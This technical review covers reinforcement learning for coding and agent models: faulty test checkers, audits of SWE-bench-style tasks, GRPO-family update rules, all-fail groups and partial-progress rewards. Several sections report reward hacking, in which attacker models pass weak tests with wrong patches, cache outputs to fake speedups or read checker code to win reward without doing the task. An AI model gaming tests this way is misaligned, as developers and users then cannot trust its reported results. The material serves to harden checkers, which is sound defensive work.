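| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests are the same in all three rows. A hackability rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and it means little without knowing which attacker was used, what it saw and how many attempts it had. Sonnet 5.5 beat the tests at least once on 35 of the 49 tasks over its three runs with part of the fix. Comparing two checkers requires using the same attack on both. None of these rates predicts how often a particular policy will exploit the tests, because a policy in training normally sees neither the fix nor the hidden tests.

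The 22.4% comes from only 49 tasks, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 36%. The tasks also came from the first two code repositories in the dataset rather than a random sample.

Hiding the fix makes the attack more realistic, but the model is then more likely to submit the real fix. This happened in 31% of Sonnet 5.5's passing patches when the fix was hidden, compared with 4% when the model could see what to avoid. When a repair is small, the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one. The model may also have memorized some fixes. One of the three mistaken tasks is a bug in Django, a web framework, and OpenAI got its model GPT-5.2 to reproduce the fix from a one-line hint.

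The last column of the table is stricter because a patch can differ from the reference and still be a valid repair. To account for this, Yao and colleagues have a model write tests for requirements in the task statement that a passing patch may violate. They keep a test only if the reference passes it and a second model, judging from the task statement alone, decides that the task asked for what the test demands. This method rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. Because attempts at the same task often share a fault, a cheaper version audits a few attempts and reuses the resulting tests on the others. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the faults the full method found, at 15.4% of the cost.

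Results still depend heavily on the standard of proof. On DeepSWE, one of those five benchmarks, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing attempts. Rajan confirmed 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passing ones, or 0.9%. He counted a patch as wrong only if it gave a different result on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed. The two audits covered different models and attempts, and Rajan calls the lower figure a minimum, but the gap is too wide to treat either figure as a settled error rate.

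The same comparison works on rollouts already used for training. SWE-smith's developers released 5,016 rollouts they had used to train a coding agent, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan tested 873 of them, one per task, whose patches differed in text from the known fix. On a case described in the bug report, 19.4% of these patches gave a different result from the fix. A model classified 60 of these 169 patches as wrong, 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. One of the 60 dropped the security checks from a login service. The patches classified as wrong make up 6.9% of the 873 (95% interval 5.4% to 8.7%).

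The choice of reviewer adds about as much uncertainty as the sampling. A second model agreed with the first on 56 of the 60 cases the first had marked as wrong, and marked another 32 as wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled these cases. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did, so comparing patches with the reference can't settle which are correct either.

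Rajan also checked whether ordinary models benefit from weak tests. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arises because an attacker can hack only tasks that it can pass, and those are easier for all models. A smaller gap remained after Rajan accounted for this. An audit before training can show where wrong work would earn a reward, but not whether the policy will learn to produce it.

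### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's audits in 2026 found mostly the opposite error, tests that reject correct solutions. The first audit, reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description did not. In another 18.8%, they checked functions that the description did not mention.

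In one of these problems, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that names the function something else fails before any test of its behaviour can run. In another, the SymPy developers fixed three bugs in one change. The task describes only one, but the tests cover all three.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, which are more likely to be faulty. At least 16% of all 500 problems are faulty.

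In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* extended the work to the original SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. Model-based investigators with access to the code examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers per task, working from the same flags, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The two reviews differed most on tests that cover too little. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the model-based review. Models may therefore be worse at noticing a missing test than an unfair one, although the engineers were also more willing to call a task broken in general.

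OpenAI's first audit and Rajan's examined the same benchmark and do not contradict each other. A sample of patches that passed can reveal only false positives, and a sample of failed attempts only false negatives. One test suite can have both faults. For example, it may require a particular function name yet accept a function that does the wrong thing. The audit therefore needs hand checks of both passes and failures.

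Assigning five or six engineers to each task is too expensive for a training set with many thousands of tasks. Qwen Team instead uses a model to judge task quality. The model can open the task's files, run commands and read the tests. It then checks whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match it. The faults it has to catch include instructions that are only a few words long or refer to a private chat, and tests that require the program to reproduce a spelling mistake.

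Qwen Team compared the judge with human annotations. When the judge had examples and the reference patch, it scored 100% precision and 83% recall on clarity, and 76% precision and 87% recall on the match between instruction and tests. The match is harder to judge because the judge has to work out what the tests exercise. Qwen Team then trained a model with and without the filter. Filtering the tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left them about the same on a third.

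Bad tasks were much more common among those the policy never solved than among those it usually solved. A task with no successes may be hard or impossible, so these tasks are a good place to start an audit.

Task authors can prevent part of the mismatch by deriving the instruction and the checker from the same document. In one task from *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), for example, the agent builds an interpreter for successive versions of the Lua programming language from the published specification, and the checker runs the official test suite. Experienced engineers reviewed every task twice, but attacks on early versions of the checkers still succeeded. In a task that rewards faster encryption code, a program that stored its earlier outputs measured as 194 times faster than the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The checker now changes the inputs on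 every timed call.

### Fuzzing and mutation

Attacks by a model are limited to what that model happens to try. Fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of deliberately awkward inputs, covers known kinds of error more systematically. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated answers with known labels for arithmetic, tool calls and short programs. Some wrong answers mentioned the correct number before giving a different one, and some programs printed the expected result instead of returning it. Ray ran every answer through a checker with a deliberate bug and through a stricter one, and recorded where they disagreed.

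The disagreements show which repairs are worth making. An arithmetic checker that took the first number in the text accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 28. A check for contradictory answers changed nothing, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the remaining 28. For code, ignoring printed output cut false positives from 55 to 26 out of 100, and hidden tests removed the rest. Because Ray wrote the bugs on purpose, these figures don't show how common such bugs are in practice.

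Ray also tried existing tools. The answer-matching library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the correct value appeared in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer. A checker built on SymPy accepted none of the 60, but could read only 76% of all the answers, compared with 90% for math-verify. A third tool, jsonschema, failed to read any of the 80 faulty tool calls, so it rejected them all. An audit should therefore count unreadable answers separately from rejected ones.

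Mutation means breaking a correct solution in a known way. Lu and colleagues use a model to make variants of the reference solution that each violate exactly one requirement. The reference must pass the tests, and the original code and every variant must fail them. The model that writes the tests has no access to the variants. If a variant passes, that model receives only a description of which requirement the variant violated, what triggers the fault and what goes wrong, so it can't write a test that just recognises the altered lines.

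For scientific tasks, Rajan mutated the output instead of the code, by rescaling numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows or inserting invalid values. Five of the 40 checkers accepted some clearly wrong output. One of them accepted a table in which every location was replaced with "not a number", because it checked only the number of rows and the lowest value. Model attackers had beaten none of these five checkers. Such attackers look for shortcuts to a reward, whereas mutation exposes loose tolerances and fields that the checker never reads.

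### Repairing tasks and testing the repairs

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired 391 of the 731 original tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing flags raised by automated audits. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, and more than half of those flags claimed that the instruction gave away the solution. For the rest, their rule was that the instruction must state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the solution achieves it. They never rewrote a test to fit an instruction. Where the tests covered too little, they discarded 33 tasks and repaired one.

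To test a rewritten instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference wrote a solution from the new text alone. The team kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good test for false negatives because the engineer could not know the reference's hidden details. It does little to detect false positives, and finding those requires new tests.

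Models can write such tests easily but often get them wrong. When Rajan had a model write tests to block known exploits, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference solution. One used a wrong import, and another asserted the opposite of the function's documented behavior. Adding tests like these to a checker that accepts some wrong patches would make it reject correct ones.

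Using a second model to check whether each test blocked its exploit was unreliable. Rajan could verify 61 of its positive verdicts by running the code, and 31 were right. In one run, the model marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. A repair test should therefore count only if, when run, it passes on the reference and fails on the exploit. Rajan later produced tests that met this standard for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data.

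*SWE-ABS* (2026) applies a similar rule, requiring new tests to accept the reference patch and reject a mutated one. But a test can satisfy this rule and still reject a correct solution written another way. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) therefore judges test suites against pools of correct and incorrect patches. According to Rajan, only 9.21% of model-written suites both accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones.

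Each repair can also open a new gap, so the attack has to continue. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), an attacking model reads the checker's code to find a way to earn the reward without doing the task. A second model repairs the checker, and the attacker tries again after each validated repair. Rajan reports that this process lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate in attacks on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.9% to 12.1%.

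Repairs that make tests reject fewer correct solutions can also make them accept more incorrect ones. Lu and colleagues had a model solve each task without seeing the tests, then revised the tests wherever their results seemed wrong. They measured the effect on 30 revised tasks, using another model's labels as the trusted ones. For one agent's patches, the false-negative rate fell from 68% to 34%, but the false-positive rate rose from 8% to 24%. J improved from 0.24 to 0.42. Precision fell from 84% to 79%, on a sample in which more than half of the patches were correct. If the same error rates held for a policy that succeeds 2% of the time, precision would fall from about 7% to 5%, and nearly all the reward would go to failures both before and after the repair.

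## Choosing an update rule for pass-or-fail rewards

After repairing the tasks and the checker, the designer still has to choose the formula that turns labels into advantages. Formulas that differ by a single division can put very different emphasis on easy and hard tasks. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that when rewards are 0 or 1, each of several such formulas raises a different increasing function of p, the policy's probability of success on a task.

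### What each rule maximises

REINFORCE without a baseline multiplies the slope of log π by 1 for a success and by 0 for a failure. Its average update is the slope of p, so over many tasks it maximises the average success rate.

Rejection sampling discards the failures and averages the slopes of the successes. Each task then contributes one average, whether 1 rollout in 100 succeeded or 50 did. This amounts to dividing the update by p, and the slope of p divided by p is the slope of log p. (With a fixed number of rollouts the match is only approximate, because a task with no successes contributes nothing.)

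In GRPO, subtracting the group mean leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, but dividing by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), changes its size. In a large group, therefore:

average update = slope of p ÷ √(p(1 − p))

So GRPO maximises the function of p whose derivative is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 arcsin √p. (The derivative of arcsin u is 1/√(1 − u²). Setting u = √p and applying the chain rule gives 1/(2√(p(1 − p))), and the factor of 2 cancels the one in the denominator.)

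The rule's weight is the factor that multiplies the slope of p. It sets how much a small gain in success rate on one task counts compared with the same gain on another.

| Success rate p | REINFORCE | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 8 | Rejection sampling, very large groups | Rejection sampling, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.05 | 2.61 | 100 | 7.73 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.59 | 2.47 | 20 | 6.73 |
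| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 2 | 1.99 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 4.59 | 2.47 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

In very large groups, GRPO gives a one-percentage-point gain five times as much weight on a task with a 1% success rate as on a task with a 50% success rate. Rejection sampling gives it 50 times as much. In groups of eight, these ratios fall to 1.4 and 3.9, because the lowest non-zero success rate that eight rollouts can show is 1/8 and neither formula can adjust for rarer successes. GRPO also gives a 95% task as much weight as a 5% task, so some of the training signal goes to tasks that the policy nearly always solves.

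A problem with a high weight can still produce a small update, because p responds less to the parameters when it is near 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, showed that the exact GRPO update for a single group equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average slope of the successes and that of the failures. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.33 with one success, 0.43 with two and 0.50 with four. Without GRPO's division, the multiplier is the square of the standard deviation: 0.11, 0.19 and 0.25. An evenly split group gets the largest multiplier either way, but the division narrows the relative gap. For Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that very easy and very hard problems contribute 13.9% of the total update without the division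 and 24.7% with it.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. On a single task, a policy that always succeeds maximizes all of them, so the choice matters only because it affects how tasks compete during training. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for log p. Its method, MaxRL, divides by the group mean instead of the standard deviation. Raising log p also raises a weighted mixture of the chances of at least one success in one, two, three and more attempts, which helps on tasks where success is rare. MaxRL outperformed GRPO in every setting tested, and was up to 20 times more efficient when a perfect checker could pick the best of many attempts. But *ANCORA* (2026), which describes a self-play training system, reports no large or consistent difference between the two divisions in informal runs.

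Emphasising hard tasks also magnifies the checker's mistakes, because its precision is lowest there.

### Leave-one-out, Dr. GRPO and PPO

Three other common rules also maximise p but use a baseline to reduce noise. The leave-one-out baseline for a rollout is the average reward of the others in its group. If two of eight rollouts succeed, each success gets 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86 and each failure gets 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.29. Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), introduced in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), keeps GRPO's group mean but drops the division by the standard deviation, which gives 0.75 and −0.25. Bay and Yearick show that, for a group of G rollouts, Dr. GRPO's values are always (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out values (7/8 here), so adjusting the learning rate makes the two rules identical.

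Dr. GRPO also removes the original GRPO's division by rollout length. With that division, a failed rollout of 10,000 tokens gets the same total penalty as one of 1,000 tokens, so each of its tokens gets a tenth as much. Training then discourages long failures less strongly than short ones, which may partly explain why answers grow longer during training. This bias especially affects agents because their rollouts vary so much in length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports the same bias in many open-source implementations of PPO.

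PPO's value model predicts the reward from the text so far. The prediction doesn't depend on the next token, so it is a valid baseline, and PPO also maximises p if we ignore clipping. The value model is useful for agents because it works with a single rollout per task and can assign different advantages to different turns. If the predicted chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when the agent opens the file with the faulty check, the command that opened it can get a positive advantage even if the final patch fails. But the value model adds a lot of computation, and its predictions are least reliable early in training, when it has trained on few successes.

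For most agents, leave-one-out or Dr. GRPO is a sensible default because they optimize the success rate that the designer will eventually report. GRPO's division makes more sense when most tasks are hard and the checker rarely accepts wrong work, but it can cause problems when the reward includes partial credit. MaxRL and rejection sampling suit large groups and very reliable checkers, since they put the most weight on rare successes. PPO is worth its overhead when repeating rollouts takes too many resources, or when the environment can't return to the same starting point. This advice is based on the formulas, not on a direct comparison on long agent tasks.

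### When every rollout gets the same mark

A group whose marks are all equal gives the group-based rules no signal. For G independent rollouts, the chance that all succeed is p^G and the chance that all fail is (1 − p)^G, so:

chance of equal marks = p^G + (1 − p)^G

At p = 0.05, this is about 66% for groups of 8, 44% for groups of 16 and 4% for groups of 64. At p = 0.5, it is below 1% even for groups of 8.

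The average success rate is a poor predictor of how many groups will have equal marks. A policy that solves every task half the time will have few groups with equal marks, while one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has the same 50% average, but all its groups have equal marks. Real policies can be close to the second case. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four attempts while training a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 69% of the groups, all four marks were equal, usually because every attempt failed.

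The same happens with agents. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to operate phone apps. The share of rollouts with an advantage close to zero grew from 14% at the start to 48% later in training. In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions from stored conversations, using groups of four, the most that would fit on their graphics processor. Rewarding only exact matches gave no learning signal, so they switched to a graded reward.

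A run in this state can look healthy because, as the practitioner's account *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns, the loss can keep moving while the model learns nothing. Hu and colleagues point out one reason for this. With a KL penalty, a group with equal marks still produces an update, but the update only pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

A high share of groups with equal marks isn't always a problem. In *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a study of questions about driving scenes, the share reached 100% while the average reward rose from −2.75 to +2.75. This suggests that the policy had mastered most of its training questions. All-pass and all-fail groups are therefore worth logging separately.

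### Is the group baseline biased?

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that groups with both passes and failures give a biased estimate of a task's difficulty. Suppose the true success rate is p = 0.05, each group has eight attempts, and advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. A mixed group contains at least one success, so the average success rate in such groups is about 15%, not 5%. A success therefore gets an average advantage of 0.83 instead of the 0.95 it would get using the true rate, and a failure gets −0.15 instead of −0.05. On easy tasks, the errors are reversed.

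This doesn't bias the average update, despite the paper's title. Yang and colleagues state that the baseline is unbiased over all groups. If we include the all-fail groups, where each failure gets 0, the average for failures becomes −0.044. Both averages are then exactly 7/8 of the correct values, the same harmless factor by which Dr. GRPO differs from leave-one-out.

Their correction still helped. It compares each task's success rate with a running estimate of the policy's overall success rate. On harder tasks, it increases the advantages of successes and shrinks the penalties for failures, and on easier tasks it does the opposite. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it raised GRPO's average from 46.5% to 48.7% on five mathematics benchmarks and from 64.2% to 66.8% on two coding benchmarks. The average update was not biased before the correction, so the gain probably comes from the extra emphasis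 on rare successes, as with MaxRL. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) uses a similar adjustment.

### Remedies that need no new labels

The most direct remedy for equal marks is a larger group. Bay and Yearick calculated that GRPO's average update needs 11 rollouts per task to reach 95% of its large-group value at a success rate of 50%, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5%. Using one group size for all tasks therefore wastes rollouts on medium tasks and gives hard ones too few. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives harder tasks more rollouts. But 69 attempts at one bug can take too much compute when an agent may take 100 turns per attempt.

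*DAPO* (2025) keeps the group size fixed, discards groups whose rollouts all pass or all fail, and samples more tasks until mixed groups fill the batch. This keeps the amount of useful data per update constant as the policy improves. In the paper's experiment, training reached the same performance sooner with this method. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training, because a few very long rollouts usually determine how long each batch takes. But at p = 0.05 with groups of eight, the policy has to generate about three groups for every one that training keeps.

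*Reinforce-Ada* criticizes DAPO for narrowing training to tasks of medium difficulty. The fixed group size causes this, not the discarding, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing anyway. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that discarding groups increased the computation needed and held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75.

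Designers can also avoid many groups in which every attempt gets the same mark by choosing tasks that the policy solves about half the time. Success rates change during training, so designers need to keep re-estimating them. Even a task with no successes in eight attempts could have a success rate of up to about 31%, at 95% confidence. Removing such tasks for good would lose some that the policy is about to learn, so it is better to retest them now and then.

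The remaining remedies get a signal from groups in which every attempt failed. The simplest is to replace the group mean with a fixed baseline, so that every success gets +1 and every failure gets −1. Making the sampled failures less likely shifts probability to other outputs, some of which are successes. Nie and colleagues proved that, on average, the updates from all-fail groups raise p. With groups of four, their model went from 25.5% to 73.8% on GSM8K using the fixed baseline, but only to 28.4% using the group mean and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With groups of eight, the results were 85.8% and 81.7%, so most of the advantage disappeared.

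The gap at four rollouts is hard to explain, because by Nie and colleagues' own calculation the fixed baseline's average update was only about 1.4 times as large. They attribute the gap to the signal from groups with equal marks. The starting accuracy is also low for a model of that size. Mroueh's starting model, with half a billion parameters, got 21% on the same benchmark. Part of the gain may therefore come from bringing out an ability the model already had. Consistent with this, a separate analysis found that success in a single attempt rose by 11.9 points, while the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rose by only 2.2 points.

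*Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks failures by confidence, using a method called LENS that gives the largest penalty to the wrong answer whose tokens the policy considered most probable. In the paper's runs with groups of 16 answers, every answer was wrong in about 45% of groups early in training and about 35% at the end. If the most confident wrong answer in a group has an average token probability of 0.9 and another has 0.6, the first gets a reward of −1/16 and the second −1/32. After the group's average is subtracted, training pushes the policy away from the confident mistake and towards the less confident ones. With an 8-billion-parameter model, LENS raised accuracy on MATH from 54.1% to 56.6%, and the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts from 72.7% to 75.3%.

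However, confidence doesn't show which failure came closest to success. Hu and colleagues instead add two imaginary rewards, 0 and 1, to each group before computing the advantages. A group of eight failures then has a mean reward of 0.1 instead of 0, so each failure gets a negative advantage. Their agent became much better at stopping when the screen lacked the information it needed, but they also changed the reward and added a stage of supervised training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the two extra rewards.

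Qwen Team found that tasks the policy never solves are more often defective, so all-fail groups need particular care. If a hidden test rejects every correct repair, GRPO does no harm because it gives every attempt zero advantage. A fixed baseline would penalise the correct repairs, and LENS would penalise the most confident ones hardest. Larger groups would use many more rollouts on a task that nobody can pass. Designers should therefore audit unsolved tasks before trying to get a signal from them.

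### How far training can raise success

Mroueh analysed what happens when GRPO runs for many rounds with a KL penalty of strength β. In an idealised version, where each round finds the best possible policy, the odds of success (p divided by 1 − p) follow a simple rule:

new odds = reference model's odds × exp(1 / (β√(p(1 − p))))

Here p is the success rate after the previous round, so the exponent is GRPO's weight divided by β. (Mroueh adds a small constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) The exponential is always greater than 1, so the success rate ends up above the reference model's. With β = 1 and a starting success rate of 5%, the rate rises to 84%, falls to 44% and then 28%, and settles at about 31%. A weaker penalty allows a higher final rate.

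The proof leaves out clipping and assumes the policy can represent any distribution over outputs. In an experiment with β = 0.1, one pass over the GSM8K training problems raised average success on the test questions from 21% to 37.5%. Under the idealised rule, success would be nearly certain on any question the model sometimes solved at the start, but real training takes limited steps, and the test questions were not in the training set. Some individual success rates rose and fell in line with the rule.

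If the model never answers a question correctly, its success rate stays at zero, and in the experiment the rate on such questions barely changed. Davis and Recht argue that no policy-gradient formula can help if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer. In practice, a language model gives almost every output some tiny probability, so the limit is how many samples it takes to find a correct one. A repair with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears about once in 1,250 groups of eight. Training on related tasks may make the repair more likely, and labels for partial progress can reward steps towards it. Training also can't reinforce a trick, such as special-casing a test, until the model produces it.

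### Why variety can shrink

A pass-or-fail reward also doesn't specify how a policy should divide its probability among different successes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs. The base model produces three correct ones with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and two wrong ones with 25% each. A policy that always produces the first correct output earns an average reward of 1, as does a policy that divides its probability among only the three correct outputs.

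A KL penalty breaks the tie. Of the policies that always succeed, the one closest to the base model keeps the base model's proportions among the correct outputs, here 20%, 44% and 36%. Dymetman calls this the filtered model. Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.69, compared with 2.30 for the policy that always gives the first output. With β = 0.1, the filtered model scores 1 − 0.069 = 0.93 and the other policy scores 1 − 0.23 = 0.77. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the filtered model.

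The effect of a given β depends on the base model's success rate. With the plain 0/1 reward, the best policy multiplies the base model's odds of success by exp(1/β). At β = 0.23, this raises a 10% success rate to about 90%, but a 1% success rate to only about 44%. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it.

A small penalty preserves variety in theory, but the network may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence succeeds if its first and last symbols match. The policy picks the third symbol based only on the second, without access to the first. It can still succeed reliably by repeating one symbol throughout. With β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone and almost never produced the other eight correct sequences.

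A small β causes this because any gain in success rate outweighs a large loss of variety. The same limited policy could have kept more variety by staying much closer to the filtered model, but one such alternative succeeded only about 39% of the time. Dymetman also saw collapse in a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly, because the strong early push towards success steered training towards a narrow range of outputs.

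Many recent recipes have no KL penalty, so the course of training determines which successful solutions the policy keeps producing. If the policy produces one correct repair in 6% of rollouts and another in 2%, training reinforces the first repair three times as often as the second, so the gap tends to grow.

A policy can lose variety in its approaches without its success rate falling. Suppose a policy solves each of two tasks 30% of the time, and after training it always uses one approach, which solves the first task every time and the second never. Its average success rate has risen from 30% to 50%, but its average chance of solving a task within 16 attempts has fallen from 99.7% to 50%. Measuring success over many attempts, as well as over a single attempt, reveals the loss.

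Designers can also train directly for at least one success in k attempts. This objective multiplies the gradient of the success rate p by k(1 − p)^(k − 1). For k = 8, the multiplier is 5.6 at a success rate of 5% but only 0.06 at 50%, so a task has little effect on training once the policy solves it half the time. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that, with a KL penalty, the best policy for this objective still gives successful outputs the same relative probabilities as the reference model. The smaller updates leave more room for alternative solutions, but the objective suits an agent that can make several attempts better than one that has to succeed the first time.

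## Adding labels for partial progress

A final label becomes less informative as tasks get longer, because successes become rarer and each label covers more steps. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as heating an object and putting it away. The model succeeded on 77% of tasks that need at most four steps, but only 54% of those that need more than seven. Throughout training, 39% to 47% of rollouts completed at least one subgoal but failed the task, so they received a reward of 0.

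The final label also gave contradictory signals about individual steps. At the peak, over 40% of the actions that recurred in identical situations got a positive advantage in one rollout and a negative one in another, depending on what happened later in the rollout. These conflicts average out over enough rollouts, but a hard task produces few successes to average over.

If 1% of attempts succeed, 92% of groups of eight contain no success. A progress label, which gives credit for getting part of the way, can help with these groups only if the failures within a group differ. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did in 55% of all-fail groups for a 4-billion-parameter model and 39% for a 9-billion-parameter one. A designer can measure the share of such groups on logged rollouts before building anything.

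### Where progress labels come from

The simplest progress label is a binary milestone, which code detects from a change in the environment. BEACON, a method from Wang, Yan and colleagues, detects events such as picking up an object or finishing heating it. On the long ALFWorld tasks, it reached 92.9% success, compared with 53.5% for GRPO, and the share of rollouts that contributed to learning rose from 23.7% to 82.0%. Milestones don't explain the whole gain. GiGPO, which compares actions taken in the same situation but uses only the final reward, reached 79.5%, a gain over GRPO about two thirds as large as BEACON's.

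Tasks with a test suite already have a graded measure, the share of tests passed. *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains command-line agents on this share, plus a bonus of 0.2 for passing every test. A rollout that passes nine of ten tests gets 0.9, and one that passes all ten gets 1.2. Compared with a pass-or-fail reward, this raised the share of tasks with a usable signal, meaning rewards that differ between rollouts, from 49% to 86%. The increase doesn't measure how much the agent learns from the signal. The reward still arrives only at the end of the rollout.

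ProCredit reruns the acceptance checks after every turn and rewards the change in the share that pass, counting only checks that failed at the start. On AppWorld, where agents complete tasks across simulated apps, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks, compared with 66.3% for GRPO. ProCredit's lead over the best method without progress labels was 4.1 percentage points at that size, but 1.2 at 9 billion and 0.2 at 35 billion. Ma and colleagues note that larger models produce fewer groups in which every attempt fails, so progress labels have less to add.

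Labels can be more exact when the task's creator knows the correct state at every stage. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) start with a finished, correct world, such as a retailer's complete records, and have a program corrupt it to create the task. After each turn, a scorer compares the agent's files with the known answer, stage by stage. A stage can't get more credit than any stage it depends on. The rollout's reward is 0.25 times its final progress, plus 1 if it passes.

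A 9-billion-parameter model trained with this reward had an average score of 0.29 on a set of hard computing and mathematics tasks, compared with 0.25 when trained on the same training tasks with a final label. The share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts was 0.11 with this reward and 0.06 with the final label. That difference appears to be a single task, because the reported shares are all multiples of about 1/18.

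Often no program can measure an agent's progress, as when the agent operates commercial phone apps. In *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), vivo AI Lab uses a language model to judge each step as necessary (+1), harmless but useless (0) or harmful (−1). The model also scores the whole rollout for subgoals reached and steps used. The trained agent scored 84.9 on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, but two earlier training stages and a large data pipeline also contributed to that score.

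A smaller model can instead learn to estimate progress. *PROGRM* (2025) finds the sequence of actions that successful rollouts of a task share, and labels each step by how far along that sequence it is. A model trained on these labels predicts progress in new rollouts, and the agent's reward at each step is the increase in predicted progress. Agents trained this way solved 59.3% of 150 test tasks, compared with 58.7% using a model that predicts only the final result, a difference of one task. When the labels came from the environment's own milestones, the agent solved 62.0%. Progress labels helped more clearly with recognising failure. The final-result model accepted 53% of failed rollouts as successful, compared with 18% for the progress model trained on shared actions and 4% for the one trained on milestones.

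*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) presents MiRA, a method for training web agents. MiRA divides each task into subgoals and has a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check whether the agent has reached them. It raised the success rate of Gemma3-12B, an open model, from 6.4% to 43.0% on WebArena-Lite, a set of website tasks. The 6.4% was measured before any training, so the gain reflects all of the training, not only the subgoals. WebRL, an earlier system that rewards only the final result, reached 38.4% with a different model.

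Designers can also restrict progress labels to groups of rollouts where the final label gives no signal. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) runs ordinary GRPO when a group contains both successes and failures. If every rollout fails, it switches to scores from a process reward model, which is trained to rate individual reasoning steps. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The step scores matched correctness fairly well on an easier problem set but much less well on a harder one, where many correct solutions got low scores. All-fail groups come mostly from hard problems, so VeriGate uses these scores where they are least accurate.

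### One task under three labels

Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a wake-up alarm moved to 06:00 and two other alarms, Gym and Work, turned off. Three checks determine whether a rollout succeeds. Suppose rollout A makes all three changes in five steps. Rollout B starts the same way but turns Gym back on at step 4 instead of turning Work off, then declares the task done. Each table cell gives the credit for A, then for B.

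| Step | Final label | Milestones | Change in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the alarm list | 1, 0 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0, 0 |
| 2. Set the wake-up alarm | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | +1/3, +1/3 |
| 3. Turn Gym off | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | +1/3, +1/3 |
| 4. A turns Work off, B turns Gym on | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | +1/3, −1/3 |
| 5. Declare the task done | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

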